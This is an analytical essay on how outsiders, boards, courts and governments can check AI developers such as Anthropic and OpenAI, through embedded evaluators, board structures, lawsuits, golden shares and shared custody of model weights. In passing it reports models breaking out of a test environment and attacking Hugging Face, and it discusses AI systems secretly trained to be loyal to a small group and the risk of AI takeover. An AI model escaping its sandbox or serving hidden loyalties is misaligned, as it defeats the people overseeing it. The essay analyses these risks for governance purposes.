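These channels still depend on documents that the company writes about itself. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei conceded that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Both companies have responded by giving outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

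OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI has more assessors than Anthropic, which gives METR broader access. Broad access matters most when the problem is in an area nobody thought to include in an agreement. Several assessors with different methods might catch more of the problems that OpenAI already expects.

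METR's first results show the value and limits of this access. In November it published a review of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the report had understated how fast the company's AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to its directors and trustees, so anyone on the board who relied on that one had too low an estimate. But in a separate assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

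The directors and trustees aren't limited to the public version of a Risk Report. The trustees can order a review of any report, and the reviewers see it nearly unredacted. Outside review is compulsory if a report covers models above Anthropic's threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. The board or the Trust can decide that the missing information is important even if the executives disagree. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, a judgement based mainly on what it expects from future models. Compulsory reviews may therefore soon become common.

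Reviewers receive a report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. This timing is a weakness because, if the trustees have to approve a report, they may do so before the review arrives. Anthropic has written that it may later require reviewers to finish first.

None of the assessors can block a model's training or deployment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to block training or deployment when safety lags behind capability. For now, an assessor who finds a serious problem can only tell the people who have the power to act, or publish the finding and hope those people respond.

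### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors also need employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

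The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, they wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still break the rules by sharing a particular file, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. The messages, the rules in force at the time and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff would help settle the dispute.

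Whoever is right, other researchers who notice a misleading test result now have to consider whether mentioning it to METR could cost them their jobs. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may tell each assessor. Its November agreements may do so, but unless employees know and trust the terms, they will probably say less than they are allowed to.

### When AI does the staff's work

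Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that automation could remove an old check on power. Leaders who wanted to do something drastic have always needed the help of many others, any of whom could refuse, stall or warn someone. If AI systems can do that work, a leader needs far fewer people to agree, and fewer are in a position to notice a problem. They write mainly about the seizure of states, but they count the heads of AI developers among those who might attempt it.

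They also see dangers in who controls these systems. AI workers could be loyal to the person at the top, without the divided loyalties of human staff. A small group could secretly train a model to serve its own interests, and the model might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. A few insiders might also have exclusive access to capabilities far beyond anyone else's.

The same reasoning applies to a dispute over a chief executive. If everyone who signed the letter at OpenAI in November 2023 had left, about 25 of 770 employees would have remained. The less the work depended on people, the more of it they could have kept going. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

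The table applies that figure to OpenAI's staff numbers. It assumes that 770 people normally share the human part of the work equally, only 25 stay, and the company keeps its computing power.

| Code changes that need a person | How much of the human part each person who stays can do | Share of normal output that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | An equal share | 3% |
| 88% | An equal share | 15% |
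| 88% | Ten times an equal share | 41% |
| 40% | An equal share | 61% |
| 40% | Ten times an equal share | 73% |

Counting code changes gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new training method, so a company in the second row would probably lose much more than 85% of its useful work. But the table shows how quickly a walkout could become less effective. A company could also get through a walkout without automating everything if a few loyal people could each direct many more AI agents.

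Automation could, in principle, help a board. OpenAI's directors gave in partly because they faced running a company with almost no staff. A future board in that position could keep AI agents working while it took its time hiring new staff. But it would need someone to instruct the agents and control access to them, and a chief executive will usually have arranged both before a dispute begins. A dismissed chief executive whose credentials still worked could also do far more damage with thousands of agents than with a login alone. Directors would benefit from automation only if the people with those credentials answered to the board.

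Directors would also lose informants if AI agents replaced employees. The employee who mentioned the Indian test in a hallway knew about it because people had done the work. An AI agent would tell a director about something similar only if its developer had designed it to, and the executives it might report on would normally control that design.

Anthropic recognises part of this danger in its policy. For models that can automate research, it recommends internal controls strong enough to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing them. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. It does promise to keep comprehensive logs of important AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, but whether that protects the board depends on who reads the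 results.

Current evidence doesn't show that developers can do without their staff. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. That is a large increase in speed, but a company whose researchers work twice as fast may need them as much as ever. It may even need them more, since losing a month of their work would then mean losing twice as much progress.

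Google DeepMind's figure measures human involvement more directly. In October, the lab reported no significant acceleration overall, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or their definitions differed, but neither suggests that people had become unnecessary.

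The trend still supports Davidson and colleagues. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years, with gradually less human involvement. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making this its core business plan. If the plan succeeds, employees will lose much of the leverage they had in 2023, whether to bring back a chief executive or to stop a reckless release.

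Anthropic's policy includes a test of whether its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The test would show when the staff's consent was close to no longer mattering. Anthropic's November announcement relied on the expected pace of progress instead. Trustees who wanted to know how much that consent still mattered could ask for the test result at their next briefing and ask METR to check it.

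## Who can enforce these rights, and who can override them?

Anthropic's safety policy sometimes requires the Trust's approval, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. But executives could ignore either rule, and someone would then have to sue to enforce it. Delaware law lets few people bring such a suit, and hardly any of them are members of the public that both companies promise to benefit.

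### What a shareholder needs to sue

A shareholder who thinks directors have wronged a company can bring a *derivative suit*, a case on the company's behalf in which any damages go to the company. Delaware law sets no minimum holding for such suits at ordinary corporations, so one share is enough, according to Open Casebook. But under the Delaware Code, shareholders suing to make a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against their other duties must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

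At the offer price, Google's stake implies that Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, which is 15,000 times the $2 million in stock that a listed company's shareholders need to sue. Fewer than 25,000 of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares would now be enough. The statute adds the plaintiffs' holdings together, so 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could qualify. It also counts non-voting shares, so Amazon could qualify too.

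OpenAI's commercial company is still private. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, values the Foundation's 26% stake at close to $200 billion. At that valuation, the whole company would be worth about $770 billion, and plaintiffs would need about $15 billion of stock. Only a few very large investors could bring such a case until the company goes public.

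Winning a suit is much harder than qualifying to bring one, because the law leaves directors so much discretion. The law does not treat a failure to balance interests as bad faith or disloyalty unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a plaintiff could hope for a court order against a decision but probably not for money. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict, even if a risky release would make those shares more valuable.

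A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. The report gives them some evidence, but the board chooses the objectives and standards. So an AI developer could count the patients its models helped and say little about the dangerous abilities its staff found.

Shareholders may also want the opposite of what the public wants. The duty to balance includes their financial interests, so an investor with $2 million of stock could sue directors for delaying a model too long. That suit would probably fail too, for the same reasons.

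### Why the public usually cannot sue

People harmed by a model can still sue over their own injuries. Gioino reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits. A family that wins receives compensation for past harm but gains no right to make directors follow the company's mission.

If humanity is the beneficiary, billions of people have an equal claim and will disagree about what is good for them. One group might sue to block a medical model's release because criminals could misuse it, while patients sue to get it released. The law avoids such conflicting lawsuits by leaving enforcement to owners or a public official, but if they choose not to act, nobody else can do much.

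Anthropic's Trust doesn't solve the enforcement problem, because the parties who can enforce its terms are the ones it is supposed to restrain. As Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. The holding period should stop a hostile fund from buying shares and quickly suing the trustees. But the company and its shareholders have much more reason to sue trustees who are too strict than trustees who have stopped paying attention.

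The table gives the likely positions in five disputes.

| What goes wrong | Who could go to court | Who probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's directors ignore the public benefit | Shareholders with $2 million of stock between them | Customers and the public |
| Anthropic refuses to seat a director the Trust elected | The trustees, as holders of Class T | The public |
| Anthropic's trustees neglect their purpose | Anthropic, or a group of long-standing shareholders | The public |
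| OpenAI's commercial company defies the safety committee | The Foundation, or California's attorney general | The public and most small shareholders |
| The Foundation's directors abandon its mission | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The public |

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The last two rows involve public officials because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

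The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a chance to use these powers when OpenAI restructured. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and California's Rob Bonta pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. Jennings announced in October 2025 that she would not object to the revised plan. *Not For Private Gain* compared the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome.

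| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | First proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It controls safety and security decisions, and it appoints and can remove directors |

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a share class called Class N gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the commercial company's directors. (Anthropic's Class N stock, by contrast, has no votes.) Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to vote out a director they dislike, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

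The commercial company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, merge, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new stock that carries the right to vote on directors. Most of its directors must be independent of management. It must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. A director who delayed a dangerous model would therefore have a complete defense against an investor's complaint about lost profits. But investors have little reason to sue a director who breaks the rule by putting profit first, so enforcement in such cases depends mainly on the Foundation and the two states.

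Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA criticises the new structure in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appeared on LexBlog. Delaware designed public benefit corporations to protect directors who give up profit for a good cause. OpenAI began with a mission and adopted the form to make room for profit, and Goldblatt argues that the same legal protection now covers directors who give up some of that mission for money. The objection does not hold for safety and security decisions, where the mission-only rule applies, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions fall into that category. For example, a chatbot's tendency to keep lonely users talking could count as a safety problem or as a product feature.

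The safety committee is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on these matters. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't check how far the right extends.

California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for breaching the memorandum, which neither side can end alone. The Foundation must also give the state at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposed change. The state has only a right to notice, so if it objected, it might have only three weeks to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

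Fried and Reiter regard supervision by the two state attorneys general as the main reason OpenAI can't easily discard its mission guardians. But both officials are elected politicians with many other duties, and they have reasons to keep OpenAI happy. California's memorandum begins with the company's promise to keep its headquarters in the state, and mentions the thousands of jobs it provides there. The officials had the most leverage while OpenAI wanted them not to object. They may regain that leverage if the company goes public. Fried, who thinks Sam Altman is good at getting what he wants, told Gioino that OpenAI might ask them to loosen the terms if its structure made a listing difficult.

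### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation is unlikely to sue the commercial company, because most of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring closed, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

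The two states tried to reduce this problem by keeping Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, off the commercial board. Kolter can attend all of that board's meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, but he cannot vote. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The commercial company's chief compliance officer helps provide this training, even though it is meant to prepare directors to supervise that company.

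Kolter has since supplied some of the evidence that Weissman found missing. At the Musk trial, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Several other models came out later than planned because the committee wanted more data. According to Kolter, nobody resisted. This is some of the best evidence that a formal governance right has affected the release of an AI model. It would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models were delayed and for how long, since executives might not bother to resist a delay of a few days.

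The states also required that, by late October 2026, another director serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September seems to meet this condition. Delaware asked for two such directors, so Kolter and Christiano are enough. California asked for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the committee's chair. If "current" meant already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not count. California would gain little by insisting on that reading, because a newcomer is less likely to be attached to the commercial company.

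Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

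Two months later, Christiano said AI labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now" and put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The Foundation could in theory replace every commercial director with someone who agreed with him. But Christiano would first need the support of a majority of the Foundation's directors, most of whom are also commercial directors and would be voting to replace themselves.

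The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped in a July 2026 incident, because no release was under way. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 27 June, the company's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test was not required. The committee might have used its wider authority over safety practices if it had known about the earlier escapes, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew.

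Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the commercial company. The Foundation could probably get such staff, because the memorandum requires the company to give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company was the part that "ensures safety". If most directors share that view, they are unlikely to demand staff to check the company's work.

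### What the Musk verdict decided

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission although he was neither a current owner nor a public official. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust and for *unjust enrichment*, or profiting unfairly at the charity's expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. They decided unanimously that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reports. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

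OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt overstated the verdict when he said the jurors had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts". The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, or whether Altman and Brockman had unfairly profited from it. It also had no need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

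Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Daily Journal reports that the judge had earlier refused to end the case over the time limit because Musk offered a different account of when the events happened. The jury evidently did not accept that account.

The time limit makes it hard to challenge a gradual change. OpenAI, for example, took on investors in 2019, deepened its ties with Microsoft over several years and restructured in 2025. A plaintiff who sues early may be told that the harm is too speculative, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's were when they sought an injunction. If the plaintiff waits until the harm is obvious, the three years may have passed.

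The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from bringing their own cases, since they were not parties to this one. OpenAI also briefs them regularly, so they should be able to spot a breach sooner than Musk did, but the briefings also make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

### When the government makes the demand

The attorneys general used their authority to preserve a mission, but governments can also push a developer to abandon its limits. In February 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, which can keep military contractors from using its products, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

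No vote by Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation could have made the department withdraw its demands. A government can stop buying from a company, discourage others from buying, or pass a law that the directors must obey. Directors may also be unable to find out how the military uses a model, since much of that use is secret and joining a board doesn't give them a security clearance.

Goldblatt treats the dispute as a test of the two companies' structures. OpenAI had the more elaborate protections for its mission but "did not visibly resist". Anthropic had weaker protections but a leader willing to risk the company's survival. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leader's conviction rather than to corporate form.

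The comparison shows that an elaborate governance structure isn't enough to make a company refuse a contract. OpenAI's directors could have lawfully turned this one down, and the restructuring had given them stronger legal grounds to do so than most directors have. If they judged it a safety matter, they were not allowed to consider the lost revenue.

Goldblatt's comparison is much weaker evidence that structure had no effect. It covers two companies in a single dispute, and they differed in their customers, investors, staff and probably how much they stood to lose. OpenAI may also have negotiated limits in private, or its leaders may have thought the contract was consistent with the mission. If so, the two companies disagreed about military work, and OpenAI's acceptance of the contract is weak evidence of how much its leaders would sacrifice for something they believed in.

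A company's governance structure can also affect who leads it. Anthropic's founders designed the Trust, and people prepared to give outsiders some control may also be more willing to refuse a powerful customer. At OpenAI, Altman was in charge in 2026 partly because the directors who dismissed him in 2023 could not enforce their decision.

When the dispute began, investors filled only one seat on Anthropic's board, so Dario Amodei could act on his convictions and risk a large part of the business without much fear that shareholders would elect a board to replace him. At an ordinary company, a chief executive with the same convictions might have given in or lost the job within a few months. Anthropic's governance structure may have protected Amodei even if no trustee intervened.

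But investors could not choose OpenAI's directors either, so this protection doesn't explain why only Anthropic refused. The most plausible explanation is that conviction led Anthropic to refuse, and its structure made refusing less dangerous for the person who decided. If a company with an ordinary board refused the same demand, that would suggest the structure mattered little. So would evidence that Anthropic's investors had supported Amodei throughout.

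Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether its safety committee reviewed the Pentagon contract, and an answer would settle part of the question. If the committee approved the contract, Goldblatt's case becomes stronger, because the formal safeguard was used and did not lead to visible resistance. If the committee never saw the contract, OpenAI's structure was not really tested. Goldblatt also argues that a good structure can at least make failures visible, and OpenAI's has not yet done that for this contract.

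## What rights would give an outside party real power?

Governments can also try to influence AI developers by owning part of them. In July 2026, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* that Sam Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to do the same. Anthropic had not yet discussed the idea with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

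A 5% stake would not be enough to elect a director under Delaware's default rules, and at OpenAI the Foundation appoints the whole board. A government, or a fund acting for citizens, might therefore ask for a board seat along with the stake, to help secure benefits that may be years away.

### What a seat protects

Suppose a public fund owns 5% of a developer and fills one of its seven board seats. If the developer doubles its share count and the fund gets none of the new shares, the fund's stake falls to 2.5%. The developer could also license its best model cheaply to a new company in which the fund has no stake. The fund's director would hear about the share issue, because it needs a board resolution, but the licence might never come before the board.

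Even a well-informed director has only one vote. Directors owe a duty to all shareholders, so they cannot vote against a share issue that would help the company just because it would dilute the fund's stake.

Ownership terms protect an outside party's financial stake better than board seats do. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give a public fund half of every large AI company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the fund, as the American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill. If the company later issued 20 shares to staff, it would owe the fund another 20, so the fund would keep its half even if it had no directors on the board.

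A board seat is more useful for influencing what the company does before the benefits arrive, and that influence depends on how the other six directors vote.

### How much one vote in seven is worth

The *Banzhaf index* measures how often a bloc's vote changes a result. A bloc's vote is decisive in a winning combination of blocs if the combination would lose without it. The bloc's index is its share of all decisive votes across every possible winning combination.

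On a board with blocs of four, two and one, where four votes win, the bloc of four decides every vote. The single seat and the bloc of two are never decisive, so each has a power index of zero.

If a board splits into voting blocs of three, three and one, any two blocs can win together, and each is decisive because the other would lose without it. When all three agree, none is decisive. Each bloc therefore has two of the six decisive votes, so the single seat has a third of the power, the same as each three-seat bloc.

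| Seats in each bloc | Votes needed | First bloc's power | Second bloc's power | Single seat's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 and 1 | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 1 | 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3, 3 and 1 | 5 or 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Either board | 7 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Requiring five votes helps the single seat only on the first board, where it can now supply the fifth vote. On the second board, the seat has no voting power under this rule, because its vote plus a bloc's three is no longer enough, and the two larger blocs can reach five without it.

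The value of a seat also depends on who gives it up. At Anthropic, the Trust elects four directors and the founders control the election of three. If each group votes together, an outsider who took one of the founders' seats could not change the outcome of any vote, because the Trust's four directors would still be a majority. If the outsider took one of the Trust's seats instead, the Trust would lose its majority and the outsider would decide every vote on which the two groups disagreed.

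The index also does not distinguish between breaking ties and blocking. Suppose the two blocs of three each vote yes or no at random. If four votes are needed, the blocs disagree half the time, and the single seat then decides whether the proposal passes or fails. If seven are needed, the single seat matters only when both blocs vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time, and it can only block.

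Real directors don't vote at random. If the two larger blocs agree on 95 of 100 decisions, the single seat decides at most five, though those may be the five the outsider cares about. Blocs also split, as OpenAI's insiders did when Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on each board. If an eight-seat board were split evenly, the four public directors could block any resolution but would need a fifth vote to pass their own.

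The bill would instead give the fund half of each share class and as many directors as those shares can elect. Read literally, this would make Anthropic issue a second Class T share in addition to the Trust's. The fund and the Trust could then tie in the votes for all four of the Trust's seats, which would probably leave the existing directors in office.

The bill would address the problem of a director's divided duties by letting the fund's directors put goals such as public safety and worker welfare first, even at shareholders' expense. But the proposal is untested, and companies might challenge its constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

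### The government's veto at US Steel

A veto over a few important decisions can give an outside party more power than one vote on all of them. A *golden share* gives its holder, usually a government, this kind of veto however little of the company it owns. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales, but they are rare in the United States, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

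The US government obtained veto rights over US Steel in June 2025, when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for nearly $15 billion. PublicSource reports that US Steel now needs the president's written consent to close or idle plants, move production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or buy American competitors. The president can also appoint one director.

The veto had its first known test within three months. In early September 2025 US Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying nearly 800 of them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, learned of the plan and told the chief executive that Donald Trump would block it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Invokes ‘Golden Share’ to Block U.S. Steel* (2025).

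On 19 September the company reversed its decision. The White House credited its threat to use the golden share, but US Steel would not discuss the matter, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). Transport Topics quotes Nikki Budzinski, a local member of Congress, saying the reversal came "after we put the pressure on", so the golden share may not have been the only cause. Still, a public plan, a threat and a reversal within weeks are clearer evidence that a formal right changed a decision than AI developers have given.

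The government's board seat seems to have played no part in the reversal. Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the seat two months later, in a *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025).

An AI developer would be harder to catch in time. Hundreds of steelworkers knew about the plan for Granite City two months before operations were due to stop, and the government still seems to have learned of it after they did. A few engineers could copy a model's weights to another company in an afternoon, so a veto over such transfers would be of little use without advance notice like that which Anthropic's old charter gave the Trust.

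The steelworkers' union accused US Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while the company said it was complying. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because the full agreement is secret. An AI developer could start a similar dispute by calling a new model an update or describing a launch as a research preview. A veto can also expire. The protections for Granite City end in 2027, and those for the other plants end in 2035.

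### Comparing the rights

An outside party can use any of these rights only if it learns of a plan before the company carries it out. How much power a right gives also depends on whether the party can use it alone, whether the company can get around it, and whether anyone can enforce it.

| Right | Does the holder learn in time? | Can the holder act alone? | How can the company get round it? | Can the holder enforce it? |
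|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seat | Usually, if the matter reaches the board | Only to object and inspect records | Outvote the director or decide below board level | A court can protect the seat and access to records |
| Observer seat | Only as far as the contract allows | No | Leave the observer out of sensitive discussions | Only by suing over the contract |
| Veto over named acts | Only if the company must give notice | Yes, to block | Do something similar that the list omits | Yes, if a court acts quickly enough |
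| Golden share | Only if the company must give notice | Yes, to block | Use gaps in the list, or wait for the right to expire | Yes, and a government can apply other pressure |
| Inspection with a right to publish | Yes, if access is broad and continuous | Yes, to publish | Redact the findings or ignore them | Over access, but not over what the company does next |
| Shared custody of weights or computing access (untested) | Yes, if the model needs the holder's approval to run | Yes, to block | Rebuild the missing part or train another model elsewhere | Automatically, if the technology works |

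An observer seat is the weakest of these, and Microsoft gave up the one it had at OpenAI without losing much leverage.

A veto written into a contract lets the holder sue in its own name, which avoids the limits on who can enforce a company's public purpose. But lawsuits are slow, and Ben & Jerry's directors sued only after Unilever had bypassed their trademark veto. An AI developer might finish releasing a model or transferring its weights before a judge read the court filings.

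Inspections like those METR and others already carry out at AI developers can give an outside party the warning it needs to use a veto. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI laboratories publish a register of decisions, from which competitors could learn how a company governs its models but not how it builds them. For government programmes, the proposal would let officials classify an entry's contents but not hide that the entry exists. No laboratory had published such a register when the proposal appeared.

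A public fund could combine these rights without holding a board seat. It could require the developer to register each planned release 30 days ahead, have an inspector test the model, and veto releases the inspector judged too dangerous. A director might help by noticing decisions the developer never registered, but Sanders's bill would keep material non-public information out of the public commission's annual report on its directors' work. A director who learned of a frightening test result might be able to vote on it but not tell the public.

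### Sharing custody of a model

All the rights discussed so far depend on the company or a court honouring them. Researchers have proposed ways to make a model physically unable to run without an outside party's agreement, but none has been used to control a frontier model.

One method, *model splitting*, divides a model's weights between two parties. Each request to the model has to pass through both parts, so either party can block requests by disconnecting. The developer might then try to rebuild the part it lacks. Martic, Leike and colleagues studied how hard that would be in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). They removed parts of trained image classifiers and game-playing agents and measured how much training it took to restore their performance.

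The game-playing agents were harder to restore because whoever rebuilt them had the game but no record of the trained agent's play. The type and position of the missing part mattered more than its size, so a fund could hold half of a model's weights and still have little power if that half was easy to rebuild. Martic and colleagues thought splitting might work in some settings where training was very expensive. Frontier training is very expensive, but the developer is also the party best equipped to redo it.

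Chips could enforce an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes *model locking*, in which chips would encrypt the model's weights during training and an outside body would hold the key needed to run the model outside a secured environment. The developer could still train and test the model inside that environment, so locking would do little to prevent dangerous internal use.

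Nvidia's H100 chips already have some of the necessary parts, including keys fused in at manufacture and a way to prove to a distant computer what software they are running. But these features protect cloud customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between them and hardware that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips, which a developer that owned the data centre would also have.

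A party that mainly wants a share of the benefits may prefer a copy of the model to a veto over someone else's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies jointly buy a computing cluster and train a model on it. Each country could use the model over a network or receive the weights through a licensed company or public agency. Governments have not tried this either, though Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is a commercial version. A country with a copy and enough chips could keep using the model if the partnership broke down, but the copy would gradually go out of date.

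### What these rights cost

Giving more people access to a developer's secrets increases the risk of leaks. An inspector might reveal a training method by accident, and every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Model splitting has an advantage here, since stealing one party's share doesn't yield a working model.

The holder may also come to share the company's interests. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help that company grow. Citizens could acquire the same interest through a sovereign wealth fund. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If safety delays lowered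 the companies' value by a fifth, each person would eventually lose about $200 a year, and voters might notice that loss sooner than they would notice that the delays had prevented a disaster.

Companies could capture the holder more directly. The American Action Forum expects them to use a government director to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, or to get favourable treatment on contracts. It also worries that other directors would change their votes for fear of government retaliation. Any government that awards contracts can already intimidate a company, but one with a seat on the board would also know which directors had voted against it.

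A veto can also end up serving one politician. The US Steel agreement names Trump as the person whose consent is required while he is president, and requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House, however, says the golden share belongs to whoever is president. A veto also draws its holder into the company's other disputes. By September 2026 the agreement was complicating US Steel's contract talks with its union, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026).

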